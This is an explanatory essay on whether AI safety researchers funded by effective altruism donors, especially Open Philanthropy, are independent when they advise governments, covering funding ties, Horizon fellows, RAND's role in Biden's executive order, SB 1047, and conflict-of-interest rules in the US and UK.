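# Are AI Researchers Funded by Effective Altruists Independent Experts When They Advise Governments?

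## Who funds these experts, and what would independence mean?

Philanthropies linked to effective altruism have paid, trained or given grants to many of the AI safety specialists who now advise governments. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and part of it prioritizes catastrophic risks from AI. Critics regard these specialists as advocates with an interest in the outcome. Defenders answer that the specialists are experts in a young field and that their funders gain nothing from the advice. Both sides tend to conflate three things that can each occur without the others: owning a stake in an AI company, taking money from a funder with views, and holding those views oneself.

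### Effective altruism and its largest AI funder

*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces effective altruism to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least a tenth of their earnings to highly effective charities. The founders wanted donors to compare causes by how much good each dollar did. That comparison led some adherents to shift their focus from malaria to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The shift depends on expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a small chance of losing everything can outrank a certain but limited harm.

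Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, acted on that reasoning on a larger scale than any other funder. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that AI safety had looked like "a low probability, but a really big outcome" when the organisation took it up about ten years earlier. Most of the money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the staff worked mainly for the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, for most of the organisation's history. That dependence has decreased a little. The organisation directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, and Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that over $200 million of that came from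 other donors.

The amount of this that goes to AI safety is harder to determine. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest on the movement's forum, estimates $400 million for 2025, compared with $60 million for the next funder on its list. Many of its figures are best guesses, but even large errors would not close the gap.

Open Philanthropy is not the only funder of work on AI risk. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave about $35 million in 2025 by the bulletin's estimate. His stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit with Tallinn on its board, relies largely on a 2021 gift from the programmer Vitalik Buterin. According to the institute's *Finances*, it spent $46 million in 2025, more than half on grants to other charities, and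 takes no money from AI companies. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* denies any affiliation with effective altruism. A grant from the institute therefore does not make someone an EA-funded expert, even if that person fears the same catastrophes as effective altruists.

### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023

The charge that these experts serve commercial interests is based on Open Philanthropy's links to two AI developers. The older link dates from March 2017, when it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw OpenAI's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano,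 were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The grant gave Open Philanthropy influence over OpenAI, but no equity or share of its profits.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. By then the Amodeis had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, where the ties did include equity. Anthropic (2021) announced a first major funding round of $124 million, which Tallinn led and Moskovitz joined. Another investor was Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, whose foundation also funds some AI safety research. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit that makes AI safety grants and has since renamed itself Macroscopic, invested too. So several funders of AI safety research, not only Open Philanthropy's main donor, owned part of Anthropic.

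*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico in October 2023, covered both these connections and Open Philanthropy's funding of congressional fellows and of think tanks such as RAND. By then, Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior program officer for AI governance and policy, held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board. Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016, and Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI.

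Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that money motivated the organisation, its funders or its grantees, and said that Muehlhauser held no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz pledged to put any return on his own Anthropic investment back into philanthropy, and later moved the stake out of his own hands. The pledge answers the suspicion of personal greed, but it is a weaker answer to the suspicion of bias, because the better Anthropic did, the more money Moskovitz would have for the causes he favours.

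The case for a conflict of interest also depends on whether the advice would benefit the investors, and in 2023 the two sides disagreed about that. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that government licences for advanced AI, which several Open Philanthropy grantees favoured, would entrench the few companies able to comply. Levine replied that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden those companies and spare smaller rivals. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger depends on how a law sets its thresholds and fees. Until that is known, nobody can show that the advice tended to enrich the investors.

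Two of these people later reduced their ties. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* records that Muehlhauser stepped down to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy's staff, though not at first its board, and wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that the organisation would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its grants, especially given his marriage. But Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* that he then joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025 to work on its safety policy.

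All of these ties belonged to the funder's donors and senior staff. A think-tank researcher on an Open Philanthropy grant would usually have owned no part of either company. The worry about such researchers is an indirect one, that the funder's financial or ideological interests affect which researchers it pays and what they feel free to conclude.

### FTX and the OpenAI board

Two crises, a year apart, brought these arrangements to wide attention. The first was the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was effective altruism's best-known donor, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. He had also backed efforts to reduce the danger from AI and led the funding round that followed Anthropic's $124 million round. FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic. The stake sold in 2024 for $884 million, which went towards repaying FTX's customers,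 according to Mathews and Goldman.

The collapse of FTX showed how much a small field depended on a few wealthy donors, and how little its members knew about where one donor's money came from. Like Moskovitz and Tallinn, Bankman-Fried had backed both AI safety work and an AI company. But the fraud at his exchange has no bearing on whether a grantee is right that a given model could help someone build a weapon, and Open Philanthropy's money came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, not from FTX.

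In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Two of the four directors who made the decision, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that got almost all its funding from Open Philanthropy, according to the Politico article.

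The episode fits badly with the claim that people in this network protect the value of AI companies, since the directors risked the collapse of one of the most valuable. It gives more support to a different worry, that people with strong convictions about AI may hold great power and explain their use of it poorly. Even that support is limited, because the directors cited Altman's lack of candour and did not mention extinction, Karnofsky had left the board two years earlier, and voting to remove a chief executive differs from advising a government. The dismissal is also not evidence that Open Philanthropy directed anyone.

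Both distinctions were often lost in political debate. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the US Defense Department was posting the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was placing EA-linked groups in a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Such labels cover shareholders, grantees and people who merely agree with them.

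### Four tests of independence

Four questions separate these cases better than the label does:

1. Does the adviser stand to gain money from the advice?
2. Does the adviser's employer or funder have a financial stake in the outcome, or a policy aim of its own?
3. Is the adviser already committed to a conclusion?
4. Has the adviser declared these ties, and does anyone manage them?

US criminal law focuses on money. Section 208 of Title 18, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (United States Code, 2009), applies to executive branch employees, including temporary experts known as special government employees. They commit an offence if they take part "personally and substantially", even just by giving advice, in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The interests of a spouse, minor child or business partner count as the employee's own. So do those of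 any organisation the employee works for or serves as an officer, director or trustee, and those of a prospective employer with whom the employee is negotiating.

That rule would have treated the people in this dispute differently. If Karnofsky had taken a job in a federal agency in 2023, the law would have treated his wife's Anthropic shares as his own interest. Muehlhauser owned no shares, but the company's interests would have counted as his for as long as he stayed on Anthropic's board. On a plain reading, an Open Philanthropy grant would not have created a conflict of interest for a university researcher. The statute covers the financial interests of an employer, in this case the university, but does not list those of a donor who funds a grant or a donor's wish to see a particular law passed.

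Section 208 thus covers personal gain and an employer's financial stake, but not a funder's policy aims. Open Philanthropy has such aims. Berger told Smith that the technical experts philanthropy supports now are the kind of people regulators could hire later. The statute also doesn't cover congressional staff or anyone who advises from outside the government, such as by testifying. For a special government employee on an advisory committee, the appointing official can waive the rule by certifying in writing that the need for that person outweighs the potential conflict. Members of the public can request a copy of the waiver.

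A different law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act, covers prior commitments. The text on GovInfo calls for committees "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and for safeguards against inappropriate influence by "any special interest". This approach is sensible. Experts are expected to arrive with opinions, and a committee should include a mixture of them. A committee could therefore include a member who expects an AI catastrophe, but it might be objectionable if every member did. That opinion alone also doesn't show who funds the person holding it. In a poll cited by Nolan and Forlini, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

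The balance rule is weak in practice. The National Academies have pointed out that it clearly binds committees set up by Congress, but binds those set up by the executive branch only "to the extent they are applicable", a phrase the act never defines. The *Federal Advisory Committee Membership Balance Plan* (2011), guidance from GSA, the agency that oversees such committees, leaves the method to each department and does not require equal numbers. It suggests sorting candidates by perspective, such as consumers, academia or business, but has no category for who funds their work, so ten professors with the same funder could all count as academia. In 2004 the congressional auditor, GAO, found that many agencies did not systematically gather the information they would need to judge balance. The rule also applies only to groups that give collective advice, so it does not cover a lone adviser.

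That makes disclosure important, and scientific bodies differ on how much the public should see. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), which criticises the UN's new AI panel, compares three such bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, experts declare their interests in confidence and a standing committee reviews them. Outsiders can check the medicines agency's work directly, but they have to trust the climate panel's committee. People may admit more in private, but confidentiality does little to reassure anyone who already doubts the institution.

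Open Philanthropy moved towards the confidential model. A few months after it published the details of Karnofsky's household, it generally stopped publishing such disclosures and removed most of the old ones from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives the privacy of staff and grantees as one reason. Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, staff who investigate grants must update an internal list of their relationships and financial interests at least once a year, and the legal team can require them to stand aside. The policy also discourages staff from serving on nonprofit boards. These are reasonable protections for the fairness of grants, but they do not govern what a grantee later tells a minister or a senator, so the government that takes the advice has the duty to ask about that.

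Asking experts about their interests is easier than deciding what to do about them. Tucker and colleagues want a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal, which means that experts stand aside from decisions in which they have an interest. Recusal works for shares, which an adviser can also sell. It works much less well for a grant to study AI risk, or for a belief that the risk is grave, because an expert who stood aside from every question these touched would have little left to advise on. The workable remedy for those ties is the one behind the balance rule, which is to have experts declare them and to appoint other people who do not share them.

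## What part did funded experts play in writing American AI policy?

On 13 October 2023, Brendan Bordelon published the first detailed account of these experts' work in Washington, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, in Politico. He counted more than a dozen AI fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy paid through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains technology specialists and places them in government offices and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 to fund the first group.

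### Horizon fellows in Congress

Horizon fellows worked for senators who were developing AI legislation. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for his AI plans, and each of the three senators had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing government licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows had worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

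The fellows' work there is harder to establish. An Open Philanthropy web page listed "drafting legislation" among their likely tasks, and photographs showed at least two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the senator's fellow was working on the licensing plan. Heinrich's office said that the senator decided policy and that senior aides always supervised the fellow. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI, and an aide at the Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked mostly on a 2022 law funding chipmaking and research. Senators have reason to play down a fellow's part in a bill, so these replies are weak evidence. But Bordelon did not identify any clause that a fellow wrote.

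The two sides also disagreed about how Horizon chose people. Remco Zwetsloot, its co-founder and executive director, said Horizon pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said the funder had taken no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were still consulting for it. Bordelon, however, found a document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy welcomed candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". In the same document, the funder praised ideological diversity and did not ask for any particular worldview.

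The document is compatible with Zwetsloot's denial, since inviting one kind of applicant doesn't mean rejecting the others. But such an invitation affects who applies, and a programme can end up with few sceptics without turning any away. Later evidence about the fellows' opinions is mostly anecdotal. A source close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that the fellows held a wide range of views (*Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*). Some fellows have also published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

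Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests, or draft laws that might benefit their backers. He described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". He was wrong about the funder, Open Philanthropy, which was a philanthropy whose main donor had invested in an AI company. His objection about policy interests still applies, because Open Philanthropy had aims for AI policy and its fellows worked on AI.

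His rule would apply well beyond Horizon, though. Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed to other groups that pay for congressional technology fellows, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The White House also had help from a funder outside effective altruism. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) recounted how Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic initiative, indirectly paid staff at its science office.

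David Skaggs, a former congressman who once chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked only for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He suspected that paying fellows through Horizon helped hide their link to Open Philanthropy.

### The rules for staff whom outsiders pay

Bordelon wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill, and Lazzaro (2023) repeated the claim in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The act mainly applies to agencies, which can borrow someone from a university, a state government or a qualifying nonprofit for up to two years, with a possible extension. The home organisation can keep paying the salary, and the agency can reimburse all, some or none of it. The borrowed person must obey Section 208 like any other agency employee. The act's definition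 of an agency includes a few legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress, but does not name senators' offices or committees.

Senate fellows come under Rule 41 in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*. It requires a supervisor to report anyone who works for an office for more than four weeks on outside pay, unless the person normally works less than eight hours a week. The supervisor must report who pays and how much when the work starts, every quarter and when it ends. Anyone who works full-time for more than 90 days in a year must also agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The reporting form, the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), carries a notice that the Senate will make it public.

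These rules meet about half of Skaggs's demand. The form shows that Horizon pays a fellow, but it lists only the sponsoring organisation, so a reader would have to find Horizon's donors elsewhere. The code of conduct forbids staff to advance a bill mainly for their own financial benefit but, like Section 208, does not cover a sponsor's policy goals. Fellows in the House are subject to that chamber's own ethics rules.

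### Horizon's size and funding since 2023

Horizon has grown. Founders Pledge counted more than 50 placements at an earlier stage in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors. By July 2026 Horizon advertised a community of over 100 fellows and alumni, in a notice reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). It offers base salaries from $78,000 for junior fellows to $190,000 or more for senior ones. Fellows choose which hosts to approach, and the hosts direct their work. Over 90% of alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs, so the programme continues to affect government staffing after the fellowships end.

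Horizon's funding is broader than in 2022, though how much broader is uncertain. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures gave $11.8 million (about 39%). Another 58% came through three organisations that manage charitable accounts for other donors: the National Philanthropic Trust, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable. The filings don't name the original donors, who could include Moskovitz and Tuna or people with no connection to them. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its many donors span the ideological spectrum, but outsiders can't check this from the filings.

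The same article reports that Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican offices in Congress and six with Democratic ones, and that the conservative Heritage Foundation had hosted fellows too, so partisan capture is a poor description of the programme. The article also gives an example of the overlap that worries Stretton. Republican Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Many effective altruists favour controls on chip exports to China, but so do many national security hawks. Banks's office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill.

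Zwetsloot's main defence was that Congress lacks its own technical staff and needs them to stand up to corporate lobbyists. *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* (Irwin, 2026) found that the shortage remained in October 2026, when no member of the House appeared to employ anyone directly to work only on AI, although some committees had technology specialists. Until Congress pays for more technical staff itself, whoever funds fellowships will have some say in which experts lawmakers meet.

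### RAND and Biden's executive order

Think tanks gave Open Philanthropy's grantees another way into policymaking. RAND, a large research organisation that does much of its work for the federal government, received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI, and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. Matheny had founded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and then worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. In September 2023 he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that can choose some of the company's directors.

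In the month of the first grant, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He wrote that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it, and his name, off the public internet. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, explained that the plan was not yet final and said strict rules prevent any funder from influencing RAND's analysis.

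The timing is weak evidence that the grant produced the plan. Alstott had worked alongside Matheny in the White House, and a funder worried about advanced AI would naturally choose people who already shared that worry. The secrecy is a better reason to object. Staffers were weighing a proposal from a RAND scientist that RAND had not issued, and critics of licensing had no chance to respond to it.

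RAND had more influence on the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4 of the order required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. Days before the signing, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" an upcoming executive action. In December, Politico reported that Alstott and colleagues had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for Section 4.

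RAND's spokesman described a smaller role, saying that it had supplied initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quoted him describing sharing research and expertise with policymakers as RAND's ordinary work. Both sides accept that RAND contributed to the order but differ over how much. This is the clearest case of a grantee helping to write federal AI policy, but White House officials decided what to keep, and the order contained no licensing scheme, which Alstott had promoted in April.

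### Senator Cruz's letter

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded an explanation from Matheny in September 2024. In his letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he repeated Politico's findings about the drafts and added that the order had adopted all six recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony. Such a match would be consistent with influence, but Alstott testified in public, so officials could have taken up his ideas without a private draft.

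Several of Cruz's other claims do not stand up:

- He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna.
- He described Matheny as a current Anthropic trustee. Anthropic's own account is that Matheny stepped down in December 2023, nine months before the letter, to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.
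- He presented Section 4 as a plan to control speech. The duties he listed were mainly about reporting on AI models to the government.

Matheny was a trustee in October 2023, when RAND was advising on the order, so the mistake about the trust matters less than it might seem. RAND said it had reviewed the role for conflicts and called him "financially disinterested". If so, he stood to gain nothing personally, but he still had a duty to one of the companies the order would cover. His resignation resolved that problem, but only after Biden had signed the order.

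Cruz's letter also came when the experts he attacked were losing ground. A later Politico report, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, described a loosely coordinated lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta, with support from Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who had once called himself "freaked out" by the most advanced models, now wanted to know the specific threat before he would legislate. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

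### Who paid Ben Buchanan?

Cruz also wrote to federal agencies in 2024 about their use of the IPA, arguing that borrowed AI experts might serve their organisations' funders. The case of Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who led CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, helps test this claim because records of his pay are now public. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Matheny used the IPA to bring him into the White House, where he became one of the main architects of limits on chip exports to China.

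Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, gave the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits while he worked in the White House, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his government work, whereas Horizon pays the salary of a Horizon fellow in the Senate. Open Philanthropy had paid for the centre where he built up his expertise and where his future boss in government had been his director.

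The Examiner also noted that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and that in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls. Section 208 did not cover the interests of a donor to Buchanan's university, and Anthropic's later support for the controls does not show that he acted for the company. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan said that he had complied with all legal and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

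### California's SB 1047

The clearest financial conflict arose in California and came from a company that an expert had helped to found. In February 2024 state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The final version would have required developers who spent over $100 million training a model to write and follow a safety plan, to be able to shut the model down and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year. One of the bill's official sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit that had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022. In California a sponsor proposes or helps to develop a bill and campaigns for it, so the fund was lobbying openly and legislators had no reason to mistake it for a neutral adviser.

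Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and sells tools to secure them. When Gray Swan launched publicly in July 2024, opponents of the bill said that he stood to profit, because developers would need to buy audits and safety testing. The profit was speculative, since the bill had not passed and developers could have hired other firms. But Hendrycks did have a financial interest in the bill his organisation was promoting, because he held equity in a company that might have gained customers from it.

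He announced that month that he would give up the stake. This removed the financial interest before the legislature's final votes in August, but he had held it during the earlier months when his organisation was working on the bill. He still believed that advanced AI could be catastrophic, a view he had never hidden.

The bill's opponents had far larger sums at stake. OpenAI, Google and Meta argued against it. Anthropic won amendments, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models based on their cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

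## How have public bodies handled these ties when choosing advisers and officials?

Hendrycks ended his conflict of interest by giving up his shares. The British government had already agreed a similar remedy with Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had invested in Anthropic. Hogarth became chair of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce in June 2023 and stayed in the post as it grew into the UK AISI, the government's AI testing institute, whose remit covered Anthropic.

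### Hogarth's shares and the British Taskforce

*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets out the terms for handling his investments. Officials decided that four of them, in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI, fell directly within the Taskforce's scope. He sold his holdings in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, along with one in Faculty, which was outside the scope, and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI.

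He sold the shares at their value when he took the job in June 2023, regardless of their value on the day of the sale, so he could not profit from the sale if Anthropic's value rose while he was in office, even if his institute's findings had helped cause the rise. The register omits the buyers and the sums, so outsiders have to trust the department on those.

Hogarth also remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm. He agreed to take no part in government purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, or in Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope. He also promised not to share confidential information from his public role with his outside interests. That promise is the hardest to check, because an investor could use the information without telling anyone. Still, these terms dealt with personal gain more thoroughly than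 just declaring his interests would have.

The British code of conduct is also broader than Section 208 because appointees must declare non-financial interests as well as financial ones. Non-financial interests could include an unpaid role at an advocacy group.

In 2023, The Citizens, a journalism nonprofit, asked whether the Taskforce's other members faced similar scrutiny. Byline Times published the nonprofit's findings, some of which concerned companies, in *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board, had co-founded Entrepreneur First, a firm whose investors included two founders of DeepMind. His resignation from the government research agency ARIA in September 2026 also concerned company employment, not philanthropic funding.

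Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who advised the Taskforce, founded Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Google gave Mila $10 million in three research grants that began between 2016 and 2022. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.4 million, which David Krueger, a former student of Bengio's and one of the Taskforce's expert researchers, helped secure. Judging by these amounts, anyone who doubted Bengio's independence because of money had more reason to ask about Google than about effective altruism.

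Krueger had received about $2.3 million from EA organisations, according to The Citizens, and had worked as a freelance mentor for 80,000 Hours, an EA careers group. The article does not separate research funding from personal income. Most of a research grant usually pays for staff and equipment, though it can still make a scientist dependent on the funder.

The Citizens did not identify a Taskforce decision that had favoured any of these funders. Its point about procedure was stronger, because the Taskforce had said that all appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest, but the department did not reply when The Citizens asked what that meant in practice. The public can now read in detail what Hogarth agreed to, but those details do not cover the scientists who advised him.

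### Paul Christiano's appointment in Washington

Paul Christiano, the former Open Philanthropy adviser, was one of those scientists. He had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and the British department did not say whether he still had a financial interest in it. He was also a director of Ought, a nonprofit that received $5 million from FTX's charitable fund in 2022. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising Christiano's own nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center.

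On 16 April 2024 the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, named Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. His job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, especially for abilities that might threaten national security. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* gives his qualifications:

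- He had a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley and had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models.
- He had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.
- He had started one of the first projects to test advanced models from outside the companies that built them. It later became part of METR, a nonprofit evaluator.

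Few people had done the work the job required. Most of his experience came from OpenAI and from nonprofits in or near the EA network, where much of the early work on these tests took place. A rule barring anyone with such ties would have excluded many of the qualified candidates.

A month before the announcement, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* cited at least two anonymous sources who said that staff and scientists at NIST, the federal standards agency that housed the institute, had threatened to resign over Christiano's possible appointment. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity, and one source said officials had rushed him through the hiring process.

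No staff member confirmed this by name in the article. Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director had not responded when it appeared. When the appointment became official, Ars Technica still called the staff opposition "rumors", in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*. The report may be accurate, but it is weak evidence of a widespread revolt.

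VentureBeat quoted one named expert, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. But he also understood why NIST's scientists might be apprehensive, since the agency was used to careful measurement and now had to evaluate hypothetical risks.

Christiano's opinions were more likely to affect which dangers the institute tested for than the result of any one test, which other scientists could try to repeat. But he did not choose the dangers alone. Kaushik pointed out that Biden's executive order had required NIST to work on these weapons risks. This does not fully answer the concern about Christiano's ties, because RAND, which Open Philanthropy also funded, had contributed to the order. Still, elected officials had set the priority before Christiano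 arrived.

The conflict-of-interest policy of the climate panel, the IPCC (2024), is useful for sorting his ties. It defines a conflict as the prospect of a direct and material gain, and excludes sincerely held views that bring the holder no gain. The panel treats bias separately and tries to balance it when selecting people. The policy also disregards past interests that can no longer affect a person's behaviour.

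By that standard, any OpenAI shares that Christiano still held would have been a conflict of interest, but his old role at Open Philanthropy probably would not. His views on AI risk would have been a reason to appoint colleagues who thought differently. Raimondo did appoint a varied team, including Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who studies ethics and philanthropy. His job was to bring in civil society groups. But her announcement did not cover Christiano's investments or recusals. Publishing terms like Hogarth's would have addressed the financial concern, though perhaps not the objection to Christiano's beliefs.

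### Collin Burns and control of the US centre

The Trump administration faced a different kind of tie when it chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the institute in April 2026. It had renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It dropped Burns within days. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the Commerce Department selected Chris Fall, an official from Trump's first term, while Burns was still completing the steps to join.

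The department thanked Burns and said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) reports that, according to the Washington Post's sources, the administration pushed Burns out in under a week because he had worked at Anthropic, with which it was in a dispute. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk.

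Burns's recent job at Anthropic was a good reason to ask questions, because he would have been in charge of testing its models and those of its competitors. Terms like Hogarth's could have managed that conflict of interest. If the Post's sources were right, though, the administration was less worried that Burns would favour Anthropic than that he came from a company it was fighting. Removing people for that reason makes a government's testing body more dependent on political approval.

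Later events support that concern. Fall resigned in July after three months, leaving the centre without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). The same story gives the centre's newest name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

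Critics of the arrangement feared that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

The former officials spoke anonymously, as VentureBeat's sources had in 2024, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. But part of the problem is clear without their accounts, because the centre has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. A conflict-of-interest rule for individual experts would not prevent this, because the pressure comes from the government that employs them.

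### Bengio's many roles

Public money can also complicate an adviser's position. In *One Expert, Many Seats*, the commentator Kahl (2026) traced Bengio's overlapping roles in Britain. The government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, and in April 2025 it announced plans to give Mila a £720,000 contract, without competition, to support that work. In July 2025 Bengio joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AISI. The fund later awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, for a project he leads.

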